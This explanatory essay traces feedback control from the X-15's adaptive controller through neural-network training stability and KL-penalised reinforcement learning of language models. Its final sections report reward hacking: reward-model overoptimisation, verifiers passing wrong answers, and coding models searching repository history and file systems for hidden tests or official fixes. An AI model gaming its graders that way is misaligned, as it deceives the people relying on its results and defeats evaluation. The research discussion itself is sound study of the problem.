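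The MH-96 found the stability limit by approaching it. A filter picked out oscillations near the frequency at which the loop would first become unstable. A motor raised the gain when these oscillations were weaker than a preset level and lowered it when they were stronger, so the designers didn't need accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the aim was to fly with almost no gain margin, whereas flight control designers usually require a factor of 2.

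The system flew 65 times. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed controllers in dense air and better in thin air, and NASA considered it superior for flights out of the atmosphere. In a simulator, it handled versions of the aircraft that nobody could fly without assistance.

However, other signals could imitate or hide the oscillation that the MH-96 relied on. Turbulence, electrical noise and quick stick movements contained some of the same frequencies, so the motor lowered the gain unnecessarily. Large, slow commands could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, so the gain rose past the safe limit. Thompson and Welsh found that the gain was usually off its target, though this mattered only when the error was large.

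On 15 November 1967, the MH-96 went wrong in both directions. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr, sparks from the motor of an experiment on the wing put noise into the aircraft's electrical system one minute after launch. The noise lowered the gains, which would have been almost harmless in dense air. But the MH-96 also used its gain to control the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air, arming them when the gain passed 90% and disarming them when it fell below 60%.

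The automatic rockets were therefore off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and no cockpit indicator showed this to the pilot, Michael Adams. He switched to manual rocket control. Thompson and Welsh believe that he then misread a display and turned the aircraft the wrong way. The aircraft ended up flying sideways and began to spin at about 240,000 feet.

During the spin, the violent motion and Adams's large commands masked the oscillation, and the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into thicker air, where these gains were much too high. The tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll, swung back and forth at their top speed of 26° per second, so Adams lost control of both. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and he was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr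 and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

In NASA's accounts, the MH-96 was only partly to blame. Barshi and colleagues criticise managers for not requiring proper tests of the experiment. They also criticise the aircraft's design and the ground controllers, who kept telling Adams he was doing well despite signs of trouble. Still, they attribute the break-up to the oscillation the MH-96 caused, and think it would probably not have happened if Adams had switched the system off when he took manual control. Thompson and Welsh conclude that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because its designers meant it to work despite practical difficulties like these.

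In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reported a simulation of the flight, run at MIT. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and its controller's gains oscillated. Unlike the real aircraft, it didn't recover from the spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed the flight. They concluded that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely with this controller.

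That conclusion is too strong. Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the accident from radio conversations instead of flight recordings, and they assumed the 80% loss. In NASA's accounts, the noise disturbed the gains and the rockets rather than weakening one surface. The new controller accounts for limits on how far the surfaces can move, but in the accident they had reached the limit on how fast they could move.

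### Adaptive controllers that theorists had proved stable

By 1980 theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers would stabilise a process whatever the values of its parameters. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the structure of the process, including how many lags it had. Rohrs, Gunter Stein and their colleagues showed that the system could become unstable when the process had more lags than the designer had assumed.

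The controller with k' = x² has the same weakness. With a = 1, a steady push of 1, and sensor and actuator lags of 0.1 each, the loop is stable only while k is below 16.2. The push holds the state at 1/(k − 1), which is never zero, so k keeps rising and reaches 16.2 after about 1,170 units of time. Until then the controller seems to be improving, because the error shrinks to 0.07. Then oscillations begin, and they make k rise faster. With a push of 0.1 instead of 1, the failure takes a hundred times as long to arrive.

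Rohrs and colleagues simulated a process that the designer believes has one lag, of 1 second. It also has two faster, heavily damped lags, which matter mainly for oscillations near 15 radians per second and above. The adaptive controller adjusts two settings, one that multiplies the command and one that multiplies the measured output. They tried several commands and disturbances:

| Command | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
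|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t) | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2·sin(8t) | none | no instability |
| 2 | 0.5·sin(16.1t) | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5·sin(8t) | settings drift, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | settings drift, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the lags delay an oscillation by half a cycle, so negative feedback reinforces it. The adaptive part multiplies the error by another signal, adds up the result over time and multiplies again. When both signals contain the same oscillation, the adaptive part's gain at that frequency keeps growing until the loop becomes unstable.

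The drift in the last two rows is harder to avoid, because a lasting disturbance of any frequency can cause it. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, as in the example with k' = x². Filtering the signals didn't solve the problem. Rohrs and colleagues advised engineers to use these controllers only where they could guarantee stability some other way, for instance by switching to a simpler backup.

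Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in the field, published a reply alongside the paper. He accepted the simulation results but attributed the failures to the commands used. A constant command provides only enough information to determine one setting. If the controller adjusts two, many pairs of values along a line fit equally well, and a disturbance can move the settings along that line until the loop fails. A slow, sufficiently large oscillation in the command provides enough information to determine both. Åström's advice was "don't fit a model to bad data", and he suggested adding a test signal or pausing the adaptation when the command isn't informative enough.

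Both explanations fit the results. But a designer can't always choose the commands, and the 16.1 rad/s signal that destabilised the system was informative by the usual measure. Rohrs and colleagues had already pointed this out in their paper and concluded that the information must come at low frequencies and be strong enough to overcome the destabilising effects.

### What the remedies cost

Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the later remedies into those that rely on informative commands and those that change the rule for adjusting the settings. The first group has to disturb the process to learn about it. Alexander Feldbaum described the conflict this creates in 1960, arguing that a controller of an uncertain process must both probe it and act cautiously. Machine learning researchers call it the conflict between exploration and exploitation.

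A common remedy in the second group is leakage, which pulls the settings back towards a chosen value. In the example, changing the rule to k' = x² − 0.01k stops the drift at a k of about 5.3, well below 16.2. But when there is no push, k falls to about the growth rate, and the state has to stay about 0.1 away from zero to keep k from falling further. Another remedy, the dead zone, stops the adaptation when the error is small. It also leaves a lasting error, and the designer has to know how large the disturbances can be.

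Projection stops a setting at a fixed limit. In the example, a limit of 10 on k would prevent failure, but to choose that limit, a designer must know that the growth rate is below 10 and that the loop is still stable at 10. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use projection to prove that an adaptive controller tolerates unmodelled lags if the process is linear and sensors measure its full state.

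Another method, L1 adaptive control, lets the controller learn quickly but filters the fast part out of its corrections. *L1 adaptive control* reports flight tests and applies the method to the example of Rohrs and colleagues, where it trades performance for robustness. Certification is another obstacle for aircraft and rockets. Orr and VanZwieten write in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* that it makes many adaptive methods infeasible, because engineers either can't analyse their stability in complex models or can't relate the results of that analysis to the usual requirements.

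### Control designed from recorded data

A designer can also record how a process behaves and calculate the correction directly from the record. Suppose that a process follows x(t + 1) = 2x(t) + u(t), but nobody knows this equation. The record contains two steps:

- From a state of 1, with no correction, the process moved to 2.
- From a state of 0, with a correction of 1, it moved to 1.

If the process is linear, any linear combination of recorded steps is also a possible step. Suppose the state is now 3. Three times the first step minus six times the second gives a step that starts at 3, uses a correction of −6 and ends at 0. The controller should therefore apply −6, which can be calculated from the recorded steps without working out the equation.

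In 2005, Jan Willems and colleagues proved the general result, which control theorists call the fundamental lemma. It applies to linear processes whose inputs can influence every internal state. If the recorded inputs varied enough, every stretch of behaviour L steps long is a combination of recorded stretches of that length. The record needs only inputs and outputs. But hidden modes don't affect the recorded outputs, so the lemma doesn't remove the need for detectability.

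For a process with n internal states, "varied enough" means that no weighted sum of L + n successive inputs, with fixed weights that are not all zero, is zero throughout the record. A constant input is not varied enough because each value minus the next is always zero. For a process with one input, the record needs at least 2(L + n) − 1 steps, which is 47 for four internal states and stretches of 20 steps.

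This requirement conflicts with good control. Suppose someone records the process above while a controller applies u = −1.5x, so that each state is half the one before. The process x(t + 1) = −x(t) − u(t), whose actuator pushes the opposite way, would give exactly the same record, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two. But if the designer strengthens the correction to −2.5x, the first process still settles while the second runs away.

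The designer can't turn the controller off for the recording either, because an unstable mode that doubles at each step would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁴ in 47 steps. The designer therefore needs a controller that already works, and has to add deliberate variation to its corrections.

Noise is another difficulty, because combinations of noisy stretches include behaviour that the process can't produce. One solution is to penalise combinations that use large weights. Another is to look for a single controller that stabilises every process consistent with the record, as Claudio De Persis and Pietro Tesi did in 2020. This guarantees stability only if the designer can bound the noise. If the noise is large compared with the deliberate variation, so many processes fit the record that no controller stabilises them all.

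For nonlinear processes, combining recorded steps no longer works in general. Near a resting point, De Persis and Tesi treated the nonlinear part as a small error with a known bound, which gives a controller that works only in that neighbourhood. A different approach looks for extra variables that make the process linear. For example, take

x(t + 1) = 0.5x(t), y(t + 1) = 2y(t) + x(t)² + u(t).

The x² term makes this process nonlinear, but if we define z = x², then z(t + 1) = 0.25z(t), and the equations for x, y and z are all linear. In 2024, Xu Shang, Jorge Cortés and Yang Zheng extended the fundamental lemma to processes that become linear when such variables are added. The designer doesn't have to know the extra variables, but the record must be long and varied enough to cover them.

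Many nonlinear processes have no finite set of variables that makes them exactly linear. A designer can use an approximation instead, but any guarantee of stability then depends on a bound on its error. A 2025 survey by Robin Strässer and colleagues organises work on this approach around such bounds.

A record can't supply such a bound for states the system never reached. Within 0.1 of zero, the process x' = x² − 2x differs from x' = −2x by at most 5%. If the measurements are less accurate than that, both fit the record. The process x' = −2x returns to rest from any state, but x' = x² − 2x runs away from any state above 2.

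## How is the training of neural networks kept from diverging?

Training a large neural network is another process that nobody can model in full, but the people who train it can read every number inside the network at every step. Some of the quantities that diverge during training are simple functions of those numbers.

Gradient descent is itself a feedback loop. When gradients arrive without delay, a step of size η in a bowl of curvature s changes the distance x from the bottom to

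x(t + 1) = (1 − ηs)·x(t).

With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a curvature of s = 19, each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by −0.9, so the weight overshoots but lands a little closer on the other side. With s = 21, the factor is −1.1, and each overshoot is larger than the last. Training diverges when s exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here.

A small enough step size always prevents divergence, but it slows training, because a network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions and the most sharply curved direction limits the step size for all the others. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bowl with a curvature of 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. With a step size of η = 0.09, each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by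 −0.8 and the error in the shallow direction by 0.91, so both shrink. With η = 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, so the weights diverge in the steep direction while still approaching the bottom in the shallow one.

### Momentum as a heavy ball

Momentum speeds up the shallow directions by adding a share β of the previous step to each new one:

x(t + 1) = x(t) − ηs·x(t) + β·(x(t) − x(t − 1)).

The weights now move like a heavy ball in the bowl, and friction removes a share 1 − β of the ball's speed at each step. At the stability limit the ball jumps back and forth between −x and x. Its last move was then 2x, so the equation becomes −x = x − ηs·x + 2βx, which gives

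s = (2 + 2β)/η.

With a learning rate of η = 0.1, adding momentum of β = 0.9 raises the highest curvature at which gradient descent is stable from 20 to 38. Momentum helps more in directions of low curvature. At a curvature of 0.03, plain gradient descent reduces the error by only 0.3% per step, whereas with momentum the oscillations shrink by 5.1% per step at any curvature between about 0.03 and 38. With β = 1 there is no damping, and the oscillations continue indefinitely.

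A variant called Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point to which momentum is about to carry the weights. This lowers the limit to (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η), or 13.6 in the example, which is lower than the limit without momentum. The correction for late gradients, which also looks ahead, likewise coped less well with steep directions.

### Networks train at the limit

The classical advice is to choose a step size η small enough that the curvature stays below 2/η throughout training. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature doesn't stay below this limit. They trained networks on the whole data set at every step, so no randomness was involved, and tracked the sharpness, the curvature in the most curved direction.

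In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images with η = 0.01, which puts the limit on sharpness at 200. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The weights then swung back and forth along the steepest direction, more widely each time, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. On an exact bowl, the weights would have diverged. Instead, the loss soon started falling again, though unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. They named this regime the edge of stability.

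Cutting the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run tested whether the sharpness had stopped rising by itself. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300, so something was holding it back at the limit. In runs with momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the limits given above.

Training can stay well below the limit, but it is then slow. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of one standard image network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so the step size would have to be below 0.0009 to avoid the edge throughout. On the small network, training took 3,700 steps with a step size that avoided the edge and 1,000 with a larger one.

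### How the swings flatten the curve

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained what holds the sharpness back. Imagine a valley whose walls get steeper as its floor descends. The weights bounce between the walls while they move along the floor. Let x be their distance from the floor, and let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. The rule for a bowl then becomes

x(t + 1) = −(1 + ηy)·x(t),

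so the swings grow when y is positive and shrink when it is negative.

The swings also change y. At a distance x up the wall, the loss is about ½s·x² higher than on the floor, and moving along the valley to a place with gentler walls would reduce this excess. The gradient therefore includes a push towards flatter ground, with a strength proportional to x². The pushes across the valley alternate in direction and nearly cancel, but the push towards flatter ground has the same direction on both walls. Adding it up gives

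y(t + 1) = y(t) + η·(p − q·x²/2),

where p is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and q is larger the more the steepness of the walls varies along the valley. The two equations produce a cycle:

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηp per step until it passes 2/η.
2. The swings then grow exponentially.
3. Once x exceeds √(2p/q), the push towards flatter ground is stronger than p, and the sharpness falls.
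4. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink, and the cycle starts again.

This negative feedback has no sensor, controller or designer, and it has no damping. In the continuous version of the equations, the cycles never die out, like those of a ball rolling in a frictionless valley. With p = q = 1 and the sharpness starting exactly at the limit, an initial swing of 0.1 grows to a peak of 3.8, and one of 0.01 grows to 5.0. The smaller initial swing reaches a higher peak because the sharpness has more time to rise before the correction takes effect.

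The classical theory predicts divergence because it assumes an exact bowl, where q is zero, and so leaves out the term that provides the correction. The result holds only locally, because the equations ignore further terms that matter when the swings are large. Damian and colleagues also assume that only one direction has reached the limit.

In practice, several directions often reach the limit together. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, note that k such directions involve about k² interacting quantities and that the swings are then often chaotic, so they calculate the average path instead of predicting each swing. With one direction at the limit, the sharpness can stay there only if the two pushes cancel, which requires the average of x² to be 2p/q. Putting this value into the equations gives a smooth path, which they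 call the central flow. On a range of networks, the real weights stayed close to this path over long stretches of training, and the loss along it fell steadily even when the measured loss went up and down.

They extended the method to RMSProp, which scales the step for each weight by the size of its recent gradients, and found that RMSProp's swings steer the weights towards regions where it can take larger steps. But the derivation is informal and covers only training that uses the whole data set at each step. Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness rises.

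Most real training uses a small random batch of examples at each step, and *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that the sharpness of the whole loss then need not settle near 2/η. It measures the curvature along the steps that the batches produce. *Product-Stability* (2026) proves, for simplified loss functions, that gradient descent can converge while the sharpness stays very close to 2/η. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses the root locus, a control engineering tool that shows how the modes of a feedback loop change as its gain rises. It ties the limit for a training method to the gain at which the first mode becomes unstable, which is 2 for plain gradient descent and 2 + 2β for the heavy ball.

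### Gradient clipping

Many training programs also cap the gradient's length, shortening any longer gradient to a chosen maximum. This is deliberate saturation. Saturation endangers an unstable aircraft, which runs away without enough correction, but in gradient descent too much correction causes the runaway, so limiting it helps.

Suppose the program caps the gradient at 1 in the bowl with η = 0.1 and s = 21. Each step is then at most 0.1 long, and the weight ends up swinging about 0.05 to either side of the bottom instead of diverging. It never settles at the bottom, because clipping doesn't change the curvature.

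Capping the total length of an update shrinks it in every direction, even when it is too large in only one. *MuCon* (2026) studies a more selective version that splits each update into independent directions and caps only those whose size exceeds a threshold.

### Attention scores that explode

Even when each training step is limited in size, many small steps can add up to a large change. In a language model's attention layers, the model computes a query and a key for every token (a word or part of a word). It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score, which determines how much the first token draws on the second. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how the largest score can grow steadily during training, until attention concentrates on very few tokens and the gradients spike.

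The Chinese company Moonshot AI had this problem with the optimiser Muon. In its tests, models trained with Muon learned more from the same amount of text than models trained with AdamW. But according to its report *Kimi K2* (2025), the largest attention scores in a test model with 53 billion parameters soon passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. Two existing remedies were unsuitable. One caps the scores after the model has computed them, so the queries and keys can keep growing. The other normalises the queries and keys, but Kimi K2's memory-saving form of attention never assembles the full keys when the model is in use.

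Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, uses the largest score S of each head in the current batch, which the model has already computed. If S is above 100, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √(100/S) each after the usual weight update. For S = 144, both shrink to 0.83 of their size, which reduces every score of that head to 0.69 of what it would have been. Because S is measured just before the update, the correction is one step behind. All the heads share one part of the key, and shrinking it would affect heads that don't need correction, so for that part QK-Clip shrinks only the head's query weights, by the full factor 100/S.

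Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single spike in the loss. The largest attention score rose quickly to the threshold of 100, where the correction held it until it fell below 100 after about 30% of the training. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the attention heads needed the correction at least once, and none needed it after that. To check for side effects, Moonshot trained a model with 3 billion parameters at a much stricter threshold of 30, and saw almost no change in the loss and no significant drop in test results.

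The log is good evidence that QK-Clip held the scores at 100, but weaker evidence that it prevented loss spikes, because *Kimi K2* reports no full-size run without QK-Clip. Moonshot's explanation of why Muon causes the growth is also only a hypothesis. A Muon update is equally large in every direction it contains, which may make it more likely to strengthen a direction that is already strong. A score multiplies queries by keys, so 10% growth in both raises it by 21%.

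The extra step takes a little time. *Musec* (2026) compared several Muon-type methods on three small models, and Moonshot's was the slowest on each, by up to about 6%. *Musec*'s alternative limits the momentum in each direction before the update reaches the weights.

### Keeping every expert in use

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This routing can create a runaway feedback loop. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training and becomes more useful, so the router sends it still more tokens, until a few experts process all the tokens.

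Engineers have usually countered this by adding a penalty for uneven use of the experts to the loss. A weak penalty leaves the load uneven, while a strong one makes the model worse at predicting text. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, moved the correction out of the loss. Their method, developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but not when combining their outputs. After each batch, the program counts the tokens each expert received, then lowers the expert's bias by 0.001 if the count was above average and raises it by the same amount if it was below.

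Suppose two experts score 0.80 and 0.75 for a certain kind of token, and the first has too many tokens while the second has too few. The gap closes by 0.002 per batch, so these tokens start going to the second expert after about 25 batches. Each expert's bias is a running total of past corrections and stays in place once the load is even, as in an integral controller. An ordinary integral controller adds the error itself, but this rule adds a fixed amount whatever the error's size, so it takes many steps to remove a large imbalance and can't settle exactly.

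The step size was a compromise, because at 0.0001 the load evened out slowly early in training, and at 0.01 the biases fluctuated later on. Each correction changes the difference between two biases by at most twice the step size, so a token can switch only between experts whose adjusted scores were already that close. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) bases its analysis of DeepSeek's rule on bounds of this kind.

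With the fixed-step correction, the busiest expert received 4% more tokens than average in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, compared with 72% and 52% more under the penalty. Both models also predicted text slightly better. The comparison used only one, moderate penalty strength, and a stronger penalty would have balanced the load better but harmed text prediction more. Wang and colleagues also tried corrections proportional to the error. The best of these reduced the excess from 4.4% to 2.8% but made text prediction slightly worse, so they kept the fixed step.

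The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the method in a much larger model. The load stayed balanced throughout training, and the system never had to drop tokens because an expert was full. DeepSeek also kept a penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes the common claim that the model had no balancing penalty. It also distinguishes an even load on experts from an even load on chips, since a chip that holds one busy and one lightly used expert may need no correction.

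Moonshot's later model, which chooses 16 of 896 experts for each token according to *Kimi K3* (2026), uses a different rule called quantile balancing. This rule has no step size to tune because it sets each expert's bias directly instead of adjusting it in steps. For each token in a batch, the program calculates the bias an expert would need to be chosen. If the expert should receive two of eight tokens and the three smallest biases it would need are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, a bias between 0.03 and 0.04 would have given it exactly two, so the program uses that for the next batch.

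The difficulty is that each chip sees only some of the tokens. Some systems average the values that the chips compute separately, and Kimi K3 combines rough counts from all of them. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, found a cheap way to compute the exact value. They also added a local correction, which changes the router's gradients in proportion to each expert's excess within the small batch on one group of chips. They measured the busiest expert's excess in the worst layer of a model with 7.5 billion parameters:

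| Method | Excess over a whole training step | Excess within a small batch |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the chips' values | 92% | 596% |
| Exact value | 74% | 538% |
| Exact value and local correction | 60% | 349% |

The last column shows the imbalance within small batches, which the bias cannot correct. An expert can be overloaded in one small batch and idle in the next while its total for the step stays even, so a controller that measures only the total can't detect the problem. In a longer run, the local correction again reduced the excess within small batches, from 514% to 415%, but the excess over the whole step rose from 44% to 63%.

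Neitemeier and colleagues trained only one model size, with one run per method, and didn't include DeepSeek's fixed-step rule. Their figures are for the worst layer, while DeepSeek's are averages over layers, so comparing them doesn't show which rule balances better. They also found that a correction can disturb another part of the network. In early tests, both the local correction and the older penalty made the attention scores unstable, and they had to limit the local correction.

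### Control without understanding

QK-Clip and the balancing rules work even though nobody can say in detail what an attention head or an expert does. Their designers know which quantity to control, a program measures it exactly at every step, and the effect of a correction is predictable. Shrinking the query and key weights reduces a head's scores by a known factor, whatever the head has learned, and raising an expert's bias never makes the router less likely to choose it. QK-Clip measures the scores directly, whereas the X-15's adaptive controller had to infer its stability limit from an oscillation that turbulence could imitate.

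These conditions hold only for quantities that someone has chosen to measure. Moonshot set a limit on attention scores because it had seen them explode in a test model. If something else in the network had started to grow, QK-Clip would not have responded unless the growth also raised the scores.

These loops also do not control what the network learns. A model trained on false statements can have balanced experts, attention scores below 100 and a smoothly falling loss, and still learn to repeat those statements. The loss measures only how well the model's output fits its training objective.

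The step size may have an indirect influence, since it limits the sharpness. *Product-Stability* cites several studies in which networks with lower sharpness tended to do better on new data. However, Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they didn't know whether sharp solutions differ from flat ones in any important way. Even if they do, doing better on new data of the same kind means learning the intended pattern more reliably, whether the pattern is good or bad.

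## Does damping help when the measured reward is the wrong one?

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a language model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, or a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Among answers with equal scores, training favours the ones the model already writes most often.

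Suppose a model gives answer A 30% of the time, answer B 10% and answer C 60%. The grader accepts A and B alike and rejects C. If training consists of plain gradient steps and each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the logarithm of the odds of A against B grows at the rate

(1 − p)(p_A − p_B),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two answers and p is their sum. The more common answer therefore pulls ahead. By the time the grader accepts 99% of the model's answers, A has risen to 95% and B has fallen to 4%.

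If A and B are both correct, the model has lost variety, which researchers call entropy collapse. If B is correct and A is wrong but passes the grader's check, the same equation describes reward hacking, where training raises the score but worsens what the score is meant to measure.

### A charge for moving away

A common remedy for both is to charge the model for moving away from its starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtract from each answer's score

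λ·ln(π/ρ),

where π is the answer's probability under the model in training, ρ is its probability under the starting model, and λ sets the size of the charge. An answer that has become ten times as likely costs 2.3λ. The average of ln(π/ρ) over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which has the unit nats. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge.

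The penalty is a restoring force, since it pulls the model back towards its starting point even when the model has stopped changing. PPO, the training method that Ziegler and colleagues used, also contains something closer to friction. It discourages large changes from a recent copy of the model, however far that copy is from the starting point.

Runs with the same λ sometimes ended at very different distances, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted λ automatically to hold the KL at a target, for example 8 nats. At each update, the program computes the relative error, (KL − target)/target, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies λ by 1 plus a tenth of the result. With a target of 8 nats, a KL of 10 nats gives an error of 0.25, which is limited to 0.2, so λ rises by 2%.

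This is a complete feedback controller, with a comparison of the two models' probabilities as its sensor, the target distance as its setpoint, and λ as its actuator. Each change to λ builds on the last, so λ accumulates past errors, as in integral control. The limit on each change makes the controller slow, since λ needs 35 updates to double. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a run with adaptive control began to lose reward halfway through because the model had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. An integral controller that responds too slowly can overshoot in this way.

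The size of a fixed penalty matters too. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people rated the model's answers highest when λ was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly when there was no penalty or when λ was 2. But fixed and adaptive penalties both measure only the model's distance from the starting model, not whether its answers are any good.

### True reward against distance

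Measuring how the quality of answers changes as the distance grows would take a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the large one's score, which they treated as the true reward.

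They used two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, where the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest measured reward. In both, the true reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL, the curves that fitted best were

d(α − β·d) for best-of-n,

d(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

α is the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the small reward model's errors reduce that gain as d grows. The table uses the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and assumes that the measured reward equals d, since Gao and colleagues found it roughly proportional to d. The last column shows a reward model whose errors reduce the gain twice as fast.

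| Distance d | KL in nats | Measured reward | True reward, β = 0.1 | True reward, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 7.5 | 1.9 | −3.75 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), while the measured reward keeps rising. If α is 1, a controller that holds d at exactly 5 gets the highest possible true reward when β is 0.1, but no gain over the starting point when β is 0.2. The controller's readings are the same in both cases. To choose the right setpoint from these curves, the designer has to know α and β, which Gao and colleagues could fit only because they had the true reward.

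These numbers are illustrative, because best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers per question to reach 25 nats. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. They had chosen the curve using at most 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for larger numbers well.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty made the true reward level off earlier but didn't change how much true reward the model had at a given KL distance from its starting point. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. But the penalty raised the measured reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between measured and true reward. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO's friction-like limit on how fast the policy changes seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the penalty did, and they couldn't explain why.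 Larger reward models and more comparison data improved the true reward, as one would expect from a better sensor.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a way to choose the distance from the amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, people have compared M pairs of answers, and a share s of all possible answers suits any one question. With a limit of K nats, the average gain is at most

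σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2sM))).

Once the distance passes ln(1 + 2sM), increasing it further can't raise this bound. With s = 1% and M = 100,000 comparisons, that point is 7.6 nats, and doubling the data raises it only to 8.3. A curve of this form closely fitted the paper's experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people. The formula is only a rough guide to the setpoint, because s is a theoretical quantity that nobody measures.

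The KL distance from the starting model can also stay small during a runaway. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider reward models that occasionally make enormous errors. Suppose one in 100 million of the starting model's answers wrongly scores 10,000. A model that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average measured reward by 10, with a KL of only about 0.01 nats. Kwa and colleagues think that if such errors exist, training with a controller like Ziegler's would probably leave the true reward no better than the starting model's. If errors this large are rare enough and unrelated to true quality, the KL penalty works and the true reward can keep growing.

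The two reward models they examined seemed to be of the safer kind. Giving the highest-scoring answer found by a search in 1% of responses would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Even so, they doubt that the errors in real reward models are unrelated to quality.

### Graders that accept wrong answers

A grader that only passes or fails an answer can't give it an extremely large reward by mistake. Developers use such graders, called verifiers, for mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that several recent models, such as GLM-4.5, were trained without the KL penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards. The penalty slows training and may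 not improve the result.

A verifier can still pass a wrong answer. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about what training does with such errors. Some think any hacking comes from the starting model, while others think reinforcement learning amplifies it. The opening example supports the second view, since answer A went from three times as common as B to 24 times. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ·e^(r/λ), where ρ is its starting probability and r is its score, so answers with equal scores keep their starting odds relative to each other. With λ = 0.2, A ends at 74% and B at 25%, which is still about three to one. The penalty preserves variety, but if A is the hack, its probability has nevertheless risen from 30% to 74%.

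Current models look for such shortcuts. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answer couldn't leak. Nearly every model tried to find it anyway. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the underlying storage, then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui believes models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but tests on finished models can't establish which part of training produced the behaviour.

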